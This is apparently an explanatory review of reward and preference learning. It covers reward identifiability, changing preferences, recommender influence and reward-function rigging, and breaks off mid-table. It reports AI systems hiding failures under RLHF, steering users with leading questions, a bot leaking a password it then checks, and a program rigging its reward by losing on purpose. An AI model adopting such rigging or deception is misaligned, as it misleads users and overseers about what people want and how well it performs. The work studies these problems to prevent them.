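Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the door. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will be evenly split. But each step away loses 2 in total, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step back, so the second clip has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car scrapes a wall while escaping a crash, and another speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. The summed-reward model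 favours the car about to crash, because its clip ends before the damage.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward don't guarantee this if people make no errors, if tasks can vary in length, or if each clip contains only one step. In a grid-based game, the regret model also predicted people's preferences better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. However, the regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely in a field they don't know. The summed-reward model can favour buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, while the regret model treats the purchase as a mistake.

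A person's beliefs can also be mistaken for preferences. Suppose Maya avoids the station hotel. She may think there is a 90% chance of noise that would lower her utility by 1, or a 30% chance of noise that would lower it by 3. Both give an expected loss of 0.9, so we can't tell from her choice which is true. In Kate's two-place example, we observe only how often she moves from home and how often she moves from the café. These two numbers depend on nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads, and how much she discounts the future.

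Rawat and Rust survey how economists and computer scientists reduce the number of unknowns. One way is to assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If Maya hasn't heard that the station hotel has new windows, an assistant that makes this assumption will conclude that she dislikes the hotel for some other reason. Researchers can instead assume the reward and estimate the beliefs. A study of professional tennis players assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then estimated how the players believed the direction of a serve affected their chances.

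Another method fixes the reward of one action in every state. A study of people reading serial fiction, for example, assumed that giving up on a story had a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous". If the chosen value is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people will do when conditions change.

Errors also arise when people see only part of what they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. Suppose Maya's assistant cancels a hotel and shows her only the message "Booking cancelled". She thinks there is a 75% chance that it got her deposit back. Her rating reflects the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by probability. That average is 0 if a refund is worth 1 to her and a lost deposit −3, but also if they are worth 2 and −6, or if she doesn't care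 about the deposit at all. However many times she rates that message, her ratings can't distinguish between these three possibilities.

If a learning algorithm is built on the assumption that Maya saw everything, it will rate losing the deposit as highly as getting it back. If she complains whenever she sees a loss, it will also rate hidden losses above visible ones. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF can reward a system for hiding its failures or for wasting effort on making its good work visible. Modelling what the person saw and believed can solve part of the problem, but some ambiguity may remain.

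### What interaction can add

An assistant that deals with Maya directly can change what she sees, what she knows and which options she has. If she prefers the hotel by the station, she may dislike walking or like the neighbourhood. Offering her a free taxi removes the walk, so her next choice helps to distinguish these explanations. Amin and Singh developed this idea in *Towards resolving unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2016), where the learner chooses the environments in which it observes someone. Rawat and Rust cite a later proof that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Changing the environment only helps if the person understands what has changed. If Maya doesn't notice the taxi offer, the assistant can't learn from her choice whether she dislikes walking.

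Decisions made under uncertainty reveal more about preferences than decisions where the right choice is obvious. Laidlaw and Russell use the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 20% therefore considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. But if the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would treat only the patients having heart attacks, whatever the doctor's value of c.

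The number of decisions an observer needs is

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

where ε is the acceptable error in c, δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error, and p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

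The method can also work for a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, they need to see more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold. In every case, the observer has to know the probabilities that the evidence supports, and the doctor has to minimise expected cost, which real people often fail to do. The lesson for Maya's assistant is to pay attention when she chooses between a cheap flight with a risky connection and a more expensive one with a safe connection, because almost anyone would take a flight that was both cheaper and safer.

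Researchers can also change the people instead of the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people could learn to answer in the way an algorithm assumes. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle lost points for moving and gained them for collecting coins and reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of paths. Some saw each path's summed reward or regret on the screen, some had training in how to calculate it, and others just answered a reworded question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Each group was compared with a control group:

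| Change | Intended model | People (changed/control) | Answers moved towards the model | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Summed reward | 39/42 | Yes | Better |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Summed reward | 10/10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Summed reward | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
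| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Better |
| Reworded question | Summed reward | 9/9 | Slightly | Better |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Better |

Training people to use summed reward made their answers fit the model better but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what summed reward can identify, so teaching people to follow a model doesn't help if their answers still can't identify the parts of the reward that matter. They suspect that the regret training failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people out. People in that experiment's control group also already followed the regret model fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

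Rewording the question had unpredictable effects in a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places. The wording "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider how much better or worse off the vehicle ended up, including through luck. Its only significant effect was to move their answers towards regret.

These groups were mostly small, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by eye from performance curves. They also taught participants the reward function to use. This let them check the results, but the study can't show whether the same training would change people's own preferences as well as how they express them.

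### Planning for the worst reward that still fits

When several reward functions fit all the available evidence, most methods pick one and act as if it were true. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping the whole set of candidates and choosing the action whose worst possible loss across the candidates is smallest. The loss under a candidate is the gap between the best achievable result and the result of the chosen action.

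Suppose everything Maya has said and done fits two reward functions, one that favours quiet and one that favours the station:

| Hotel | Value if she wants quiet | Value if she wants the station | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, far away | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Noisy, at the station | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairly quiet, a short walk away | 7 | 7 | 3 |

An assistant that picked one reward function arbitrarily would book one of the first two hotels and might lose 10. The cautious choice is the third hotel, although it is not the best under either reward function. But if the assistant were 95% sure that Maya wanted quiet, the silent hotel would be the better choice on average, worth 9.5 compared with 7 for the third hotel. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume that the learner has only a set of candidate reward functions, without probabilities.

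Their framework covers planning of this kind, but the algorithm they built only estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. In a small simulation, they gave it six pieces of feedback from a person whose true preference had a strength of 0.39. The reward functions that fitted the feedback gave strengths from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't even establish which policy the person preferred. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary candidate could have led to an error of 1.64. A bound this wide is mainly useful as a sign that the system should collect more feedback before acting.

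The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates, and the human model determines which candidates remain. If Maya judges decisions but the assistant assumes she is adding up rewards, it may rule out the true reward function and then plan carefully for the wrong set. If the model is too permissive, −R stays in the set alongside R, and any hotel that is best under one is worst under the other.

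## Telling a changed preference from learning, noise and outside causes

The ambiguities so far arise even if Maya's preferences stay the same. If they can change, her assistant also has to work out why her choices change. Suppose she books quiet hotels for a year and then noisy ones all spring. She may have stopped minding noise, discovered that she sleeps through it, or clicked carelessly. Her employer may have cut the travel budget, or the assistant may have caused the change by showing her mostly cheap hotels near stations.

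### A model in which preferences can move

Carroll and colleagues add changing preferences to the Markov decision process. In their dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP), θ again stands for the person's reward function, but it can take a new value at every step. One rule governs both the situation and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The model's transition function gives the probability that the next situation is s′ and the person's next reward function is θ′, given the current situation s, the current reward function θ and the system's action a. If only one θ is possible, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process.

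Carroll and colleagues use θ for everything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. Maya's θ therefore changes when she reads that a hotel has new windows, even if she cares about noise as much as ever. The model allows for both learning and changes of taste, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

Influence is the part of a change that would not have happened without the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues define it by comparing the system's policy with an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. The inaction baseline is the probability distribution over the courses θ could take under the inaction policy. A system influences someone if its policy makes any course of θ more or less likely than under the baseline.

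Suppose the users of a film service all start out preferring comedies. Each week, 2% of those who still prefer comedies come to prefer documentaries if the service does nothing, or 5% if it promotes documentaries, and nobody switches back. After ten weeks, 18% have switched without the promotions and 40% with them, so the promotions raise the share by 22 percentage points. If the promotions put nobody off documentaries, about 18 of every 40 people who switched with them would have switched anyway. But a user's viewing record can't show whether she would have, because it covers only what she did with the promotions. Her inaction baseline is never observed, so researchers have to use other people as a comparison.

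The inaction policy is also hard to define in practice. A film service has to show something, and an alphabetical list would lead to different viewing habits from a list of the most popular films. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where the inaction policy is especially hard to define.

### Four explanations for one log

Suppose that in January, 30% of the films people choose on the service are documentaries and 70% are comedies. The service then starts to show more documentaries, and by June they make up 60% of the films chosen. Rewards in the Bradley–Terry model add up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other. The log-odds of choosing a documentary rise from ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, an increase of 1.25.

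At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What rose by 1.25 |
|---|---|
| Taste: people came to like documentaries by watching them | How much they enjoy documentaries compared with comedies |
| Discovery: they would always have liked documentaries but had hardly tried any | How much they expect to enjoy them |
| Prominence: documentaries moved to the top of the page, where people look first | The advantage of the position |
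| Outside drift: an election made people keener on documentaries | How much they enjoy them, which would have risen without the service |

Each of these predicts a 60% share in June, as does any mixture that adds up to 1.25, so adding more users to the log would not distinguish between them.

### What comparison groups add

Suppose that in January the service picked some users at random and left them with the ordinary page, which gives both genres equal space. By June, documentaries make up 40% of this group's choices, a rise of 0.44 in log-odds without any extra exposure. Because the service chose the groups at random, they had similar tastes on average in January and lived through the same election. Outside drift therefore explains 0.44 of the increase in the main group, and the extra exposure explains the other 0.81.

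This calculation assumes that the two groups didn't affect each other, for example by recommending films to friends. It also assumes that the effects of drift and exposure add up in log-odds. In percentage points, the split would be 10 for drift and 20 for exposure. The comparison group still saw recommendations, so 0.81 is the effect of the extra documentaries, not of the whole service compared with making no recommendations.

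The 0.81 could still be taste, discovery, prominence or a mixture. To separate them, the service could make three additions to the experiment:

- equal prominence: in June, everyone gets the ordinary page, so any remaining difference can't come from the layout
- full information: another random group keeps the ordinary page throughout but gets reviews, trailers and samples of both genres
- a period after withdrawal: everyone stays on the ordinary page for several more months, and the service measures their choices again

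Suppose the June results on the ordinary page are as follows:

| Group | Share choosing documentaries | Log-odds above the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 40% | 0 |
| Full information | 45% | 0.20 |
| Extra exposure, now ended | 50% | 0.41 |

The exposed group's lead was 0.81 during the promotions, and removing them halved it, so prominence explains about 0.4. Of the remaining 0.4, discovery accounts for 0.2, because information alone produces a lead of that size, and the other 0.2 is a change of taste.

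The split between discovery and changed taste is the least certain part of this calculation. As with Kate and the new café, people may not know whether they like documentaries until they have watched several, and watching them may itself change their taste. If the samples are too short to inform people fully, the calculation overstates the change in taste. If they are long enough to inform people fully, they also add exposure, so the calculation may understate the change.

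The months after withdrawal help show how long the change lasts. An effect of layout should end as soon as the layout changes, while a habit may take weeks to fade. If the exposed group's share has dropped from 50% to 45% by December and the other groups' shares haven't changed, the change of taste was temporary. If it is still 50%, the change has lasted, but it could reflect either taste or knowledge, because people also remember what they have discovered.

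### When past choices decide what people see

Services usually promote documentaries to people who have already watched some. What people see then depends on what they like, and this confounding makes it hard to separate the effect of exposure from the preference that led to it.

Suppose half the users are fans who choose a documentary 70% of the time, and the other half choose one 20% of the time. The service promotes documentaries to anyone whose last choice was a documentary, and the promotions have no effect. Most people who see the promotions are fans, so this group still chooses documentaries 59% of the time, compared with 34% for everyone else. An analyst who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the promotions caused the difference.

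Comparing each person with herself seems to solve this. Suppose the log-odds that she picks a documentary are α + βX, where α is her lasting taste, X is 1 in weeks when she sees promotions and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of the promotions. Take people who saw promotions in one week out of two and picked a documentary in just one of those weeks. The chance that they picked it in the week with promotions is

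e^β / (1 + e^β)

The lasting taste α has cancelled out, so if β is 0.81, the chance is 69% for fans and non-fans alike. With unlimited data from two weeks, an analyst could work out β exactly.

But the cancellation requires that the first week's choice doesn't affect who sees promotions in the second week. Suppose everyone sees promotions in week one, and the service continues them for 90% of those who picked a documentary and 10% of those who didn't. The people who lose the promotions are mostly people who ignored them. Among those who lost them and picked a documentary exactly once, only 20% picked it in the week with promotions, so the promotions seem to put people off.

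Bonhomme, Dano and Graham (2023), in *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate*, study how much one can learn about β when exposure may depend in any way on past choices and hidden tastes. They prove that for most standard models, including this one, the data cannot determine the exact value of β, however many weeks the record covers. The data do limit β to a range, which in simulated examples was fairly narrow after two weeks and shrank quickly with three or four. But a coin flip decided each exposure in those examples, and they warn that the range could be wider with other kinds of feedback.

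They also show how to recover β exactly if exposure depends only on recorded choices and past exposure, not directly on hidden tastes. The analyst weights each record by 1 divided by the probability of the exposure that person received. In the example, someone who picked a documentary and still lost the promotions counts 10 times, while someone who ignored the promotions and lost them counts 1.1 times. This weighting brings the 20% back to 69%.

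A recommender that chooses promotions using only its own logs satisfies this condition for the films it promotes, and its developers can record the probabilities. The condition fails when people search for documentaries themselves, because fans search more. It also fails if the service always continues the promotions for people who picked a documentary, because then there is nobody in that group whose promotions stopped and who could be counted 10 times.

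### Habit or lasting taste

Economists have studied a similar question for decades in settings without a recommender. Shoppers who buy the same brand week after week may have liked it all along, or buying it once may have made them more likely to buy it again, which economists call state dependence. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) applies this distinction to supermarket purchases and attributes state dependence to habits and the cost of switching brands. Only a habit that makes people enjoy the brand more would be a change of preference in the sense used here. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) calls persistence from state dependence "true dynamics" and persistence from lasting differences between people "spurious dynamics".

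The order of choices can separate state dependence from lasting taste. Suppose people choose a documentary (D) or a comedy (C) each week, and choosing a documentary raises the log-odds of choosing another the next week by g. Some people choose DDCC over four weeks and others choose DCDC. Both sequences start with a documentary, end with a comedy and contain two of each, so a lasting taste for documentaries doesn't favor either one. State dependence makes DDCC e^g times as common as DCDC. The two are equally common if g is 0, and DDCC is 2.25 times as common if g is 0.81.

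This works only if people's lasting tastes stay fixed and the random part of each choice doesn't carry over into the next. If someone's taste for documentaries slowly fades, or they are in a serious mood for a fortnight, DDCC will also be more common, and the calculation will indicate a habit they don't have. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) describes a test for this kind of problem. If preferences are fixed and each choice is independent of the others, shuffling the weeks in which people faced the same situation shouldn't make any sequence more or less likely. If the data fail the test, something has carried over from week to week, but the test can't show whether it was habit, a lasting mood or a changing taste.

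A longer record helps estimate each person's lasting taste, as *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* points out for its own model. But taste is also less likely to have stayed fixed throughout a longer record, so the assumption of a fixed taste is least plausible for the long records that help most with the estimate.

### Learning the effect of a system's own outputs

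Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Similarly, the film service would aim to learn what someone with a given viewing record would choose if it showed her something else.

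They prove that this is impossible, without further assumptions, if the same record always leads to the same recommendation. If everyone who watched five documentaries last month sees promotions, their later choices could come from the promotions or from the taste that led them to watch five. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find three conditions under which the effect becomes identifiable:

- The system makes some recommendations at random, so that people with the same record see different things. Conclusions hold only for recommendations that people with that record had some chance of receiving.
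- The system's rule is more complicated than the direct link between records and choices. Suppose choices depend on past viewing in a straight line, while recommendations follow a curve. Any curve in people's choices must then come from the recommendations.
- The system's output jumps at a threshold, while people's tastes change smoothly. Those who watched five documentaries probably resemble those who watched four, so a jump in their choices can be attributed to the promotions. Using this result away from the threshold requires the effects of taste and promotion to add up.

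All three require the service to log what it showed people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the conditions on simulated outcomes built from census income records. Giving a model the system's past outputs made its predictions for a new system worse when none of the conditions held, but helped it predict accurately when any one of them did.

The analysis also assumes that recommendations don't change the records themselves. That is reasonable for a single loan, but in a continuing relationship this month's recommendations become part of next month's record. Random variation is the most dependable of the three conditions because it doesn't require knowing the shape of anyone's preferences, but the paper notes that companies may avoid it to protect users or their own business. A chatbot already picks its words partly at random, but this helps only if its possible replies differ in the feature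 whose effect is in question, such as which side of an argument they take.

Research on recommenders often assumes the answer instead. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), common methods such as matrix factorisation treat preferences as static, so they would attribute the whole rise of 1.25 to tastes that were there from the start. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) assumes a formula for how content changes people's preferences. If the system knows a user's initial preferences and has a varied enough catalogue, the paper's algorithm can choose a mix of content that leaves those preferences roughly unchanged. A service that wanted to avoid influencing its users could use this algorithm, but the service would first need to learn both the formula and the initial preferences from data.

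### How much people's answers move by themselves

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable people's moral choices are by asking them to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the cases appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five planned sessions, which spanned up to two weeks.

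Participants changed their answer to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They changed more often when the case was hard by their own standards and when they weighed more features. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (rank correlation −0.12). They then divided people at the median on both measures:

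| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, having started with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many features, but changed their relative importance |

Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but that model was less accurate for all four groups.

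Noise alone could produce part of this pattern. Random choices can't be predicted, and a model fitted to 60 noisy choices will differ from session to session even if the person's priorities don't. But for people who were unstable on both measures, errors also grew with the number of questions since training, significantly so for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. This is harder to explain by noise, because noise of a constant size wouldn't make predictions worse over time.

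Researchers can measure noise directly by repeating cases within a session as well as between sessions. Suppose someone has a fixed preference but gives the opposite answer by mistake 10% of the time. Two of her answers to the same case will differ 18% of the time, whether she gives them on the same day or two weeks apart. If her answers differ 18% of the time within a session but 30% of the time between sessions, something has changed that lasts longer than a session.

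People's choices can change even when their moral views don't. People who came to rely on fewer features when choosing may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should probably ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had made up their minds. Choices alone can't show which happened, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

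No assistant was trying to help or persuade the participants, so the study gives a rough idea of how much such choices change without one. But answering 60 questions about kidneys several times in two weeks may itself change someone's mind, so the study isn't a pure inaction baseline. The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete enough sessions to be included.

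### Following a preference without knowing why it moved

Some training methods for language models try to keep up with changing preferences without explaining the change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO) by giving less weight to older comparisons. If the present is step T, a comparison made at step t gets the weight

γ^(T − t − 1)

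where γ is between 0 and 1. In most of their language-model experiments γ was 0.95, so the newest comparisons count fully, those 14 steps older count about half as much, and those 50 steps older count 8%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The researchers allow any pattern of change, but their theoretical guarantee assumes that they know an upper limit on the total change and have enough data at every step. The guarantee is weaker than the usual one for fixed preferences. With 16 times as much data, the usual bound on the loss falls to a quarter of its size, while theirs falls only to a half if the total change stays the same.

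In one experiment, Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 comparisons, switching from one reward model to another at a chosen step. In another, they gradually replaced survey answers from the United States with answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Giving recent comparisons more weight when training Llama-2-7B made it nearly 10 percentage points better than ordinary DPO at predicting the final survey preferences. In the reward model experiment, the advantage was up to about 20 points when the switch came late and changed most labels. When preferences stayed the same, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to the prompt barely improved ordinary DPO.

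*ARF-RLHF* (2025) tests another tracking method by switching the training data every 500 steps, for example from general instructions to school mathematics problems. In these tests, the researchers impose the change, and the latest labels are correct by construction. The results show that the methods can follow a change, but in none of the tests did the model's own answers cause it.

Son and colleagues attribute changing preferences to outside causes such as new information and cultural trends. But their formula weights a comparison only by its age, so it does not distinguish a preference shifted by the system from one shifted by the news. In the film example, a tracker would estimate by June that people choose documentaries 60% of the time. That estimate is accurate while the promotions continue, but the share drops to 50% when they end, because half of the exposure effect came from the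 page.

Discounting older answers also wastes data if someone's answers vary only because of noise. With γ at 0.95 and equal numbers of comparisons per step, 100 steps of discounted data give about the same precision as 39 equally weighted steps. Son and colleagues saw no harm from this with thousands of comparisons, but one person provides far fewer. Keswani and colleagues argue that giving recent choices more weight suits real changes of mind, while random variation calls for methods that are robust to noise, so developers need to know which they are dealing with.

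Response times and later judgments could also help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer a person's current reward function from examples in its prompt, without retraining. The paper argues that also recording how long people take to choose makes the reward identifiable. Response times may show more accurately what someone prefers now, but they don't show why it differs from what she preferred before. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for asking people to judge an answer again after they have seen its consequences. If Maya liked the noisy hotel when she booked it and regrets it after a bad night, she has learned something about the hotel, and her assistant has no reason to conclude that her taste has changed.

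## When the system can steer the answer it learns

An assistant that can predict how its recommendations affect Maya's choices can use that knowledge to raise its own score. Suppose its developers score its bookings by whatever preference it has learned by the end of the year. Quiet hotels near her meetings are rare, so it can score at most 6 out of 10 if it learns she wants quiet, but 9 if it learns she wants to be near the station. It could raise its best possible score by 3 by asking a few leading questions that get her to answer "station", even if she still can't sleep through noise.

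In ordinary RLHF, developers finish fitting the reward model before they train the language model to maximise it, so the language model can't affect the choices used to fit the reward model. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. Such a system can score well by maximising the reward function it has learned, or by influencing the person's feedback so that it learns one that is easy to maximise.

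A small new ability can let a system steer the answer it learns. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for letting in users who know a password. While the bot only checks passwords, it can't affect who knows the password. Once it can also send messages, it can earn more by telling users the password and then asking them for it. *REALab* (2020) predicts that feedback the system can influence will become the norm in important applications of reinforcement learning, especially where the feedback has to come from people.

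### The banker and the doctor

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child choosing between two careers. The reward function R_B rewards becoming a banker, and R_D rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will get a reward of 10 if R_B is correct and only 1 if R_D is. To find out which is correct, the child asks one parent and accepts the answer.

This rule is the child's learning process, ρ. It gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h, the record of everything the child did and observed. There are four possible worlds, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The child starts with a probability for each world, called the prior, ξ. It then picks the policy π with the highest value of

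V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

The policy affects the history, and the history determines both how much the child achieves and which reward function measures the achievement. How much control this gives the child depends on what it believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
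| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, and all four worlds are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents are sure to disagree in this way, the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so it asks the mother.

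### Learning a fact or choosing an answer

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only gathers evidence about a fact that the system's actions can't alter. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns reward functions to worlds, such that for every complete history h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

Here μ is a possible world. The history affects the reward function only by changing the probabilities of the worlds. When the parents agree, η assigns R_B to world BB and R_D to world DD, and the child can learn which world it is in by asking either parent.

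Being unriggable is a weaker condition, which concerns only averages. Let e_ρ(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities:

e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

The process is unriggable if, from any point h_m that the system might reach, the expected value

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h)

is the same for every policy π. With independent parents, it is half of R_B plus half of R_D whichever parent the child asks.

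Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because of a property of Bayes' rule. The probability you hold now equals the average of the probabilities you might hold after seeing the evidence. If you expected the evidence to make you more confident on average, you should be more confident already. The policy therefore can't change the average probability of any world, so it can't change the average probability of a reward function that depends only on the world.

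The example of the independent parents shows that a process can be unriggable but still influenceable. If the child hears "banker" from its mother, it becomes certain of R_B while world BD is still possible, so η would have to assign R_B to BD. By the same reasoning, if it hears "doctor" from its father, η would have to assign R_D to BD. No rule can do both. BD has no right career for the child to discover, because the answer depends on which parent it asks.

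In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared uninfluenceable learning to a medical treatment that has no effect on any patient, and unriggable learning to one whose average effect is zero. Asking the father instead of the mother changes the answer from "banker" to "doctor" in world BD and from "doctor" to "banker" in world DB, and the two changes cancel out.

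### When the converse holds

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every history.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 post, explains this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. The ghost waits until the child has picked a parent, then possesses that parent and answers with its own opinion. The child faces the same odds as with independent parents, but is now learning a fact, the ghost's opinion.

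The two cases differ once the child learns something extra. If the parents are independent and the child reads in its mother's diary that she favours banking, asking her will certainly give "banker", while asking the father still gives it half the time, so the process has become riggable. If the child finds the ghost's diary instead, the odds shift equally for both parents and the process stays unriggable. Months of Maya's messages give an assistant the kind of information the mother's diary gives the child, so a process that was unriggable only because the assistant knew so little about her probably won't stay that way.

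A chess example shows how an unriggable process can still go wrong. A program tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the program plays white and earns 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the program plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the program swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the program earns its reward by losing. Against an equal opponent, and ignoring draws, playing to win earns about 0.5 on average, while losing on purpose earns nearly 1. The program gains from the swap because it pairs each side with the reward function that is easier to earn from that side.

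The converse theorem doesn't fix this. The uninfluenceable counterpart has the same average reward function after every history, so its best policy is still to swap and lose. The theorem guarantees that the system is learning some fact, but not that anyone wanted it to learn that fact.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the paper, makes a similar point with two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI system must find out whether people want cake or death. If it asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, that counts as proper learning, although it will be wrong half the time. Working out which guard is honest, and obeying him only once the system is certain, seems more sensible but is riggable. If death is easier to provide and the honest guard is likely to say "cake", the system can stop investigating just before it becomes certain, or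 force him to say "death".

### Paying for an easier goal

A riggable learner may even accept a certain loss to get the reward function it prefers. Take the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother costs 1 whichever career is right:

| Whom the child asks | Reward under R_B | Reward under R_D | Reward function it ends up with | Score it expects |
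|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions, but the child still asks the mother, because asking her earns 9 under R_B while asking him earns 1 under R_D. If the child knew which career was right, it would always ask the father.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never makes this kind of sacrifice. For every riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions to its possible answers makes the best policy incur a guaranteed loss. But a riggable learner won't necessarily do so with the rewards it actually has. If both careers gave a reward of 10, for example, the child would have no reason to accept an extra loss to hear its mother's answer.

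### Learning what the person would have said

The proposed remedy is to change what the system is asked to learn so that it can't influence the answer. Suppose developers tell a system to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The system can't alter it, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can influence the process by writing its own note. If they instead specify what someone would have written had the developers never switched the system on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The system can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

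In general, developers choose a default policy, π₀. For each possible world, the system works out which histories that policy would have produced and what it would have learned from them:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

For Maya, the default might be to show her a plain list of hotels and ask a neutral question. The assistant can take any action, but the score for its bookings depends on what she would have answered after seeing the plain list.

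Armstrong and colleagues tested this on the career example in a small grid. The learner starts with the money one square to the north, the stethoscope one square to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money earns 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and every move costs 0.1. Until the learner asks a parent, it gives each reward function a probability of 50%. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The researchers trained an ordinary learner and a counterfactual learner 1,000 times in each setup, using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The scores below are those of the policies they settled on:

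| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | What the counterfactual learner does | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
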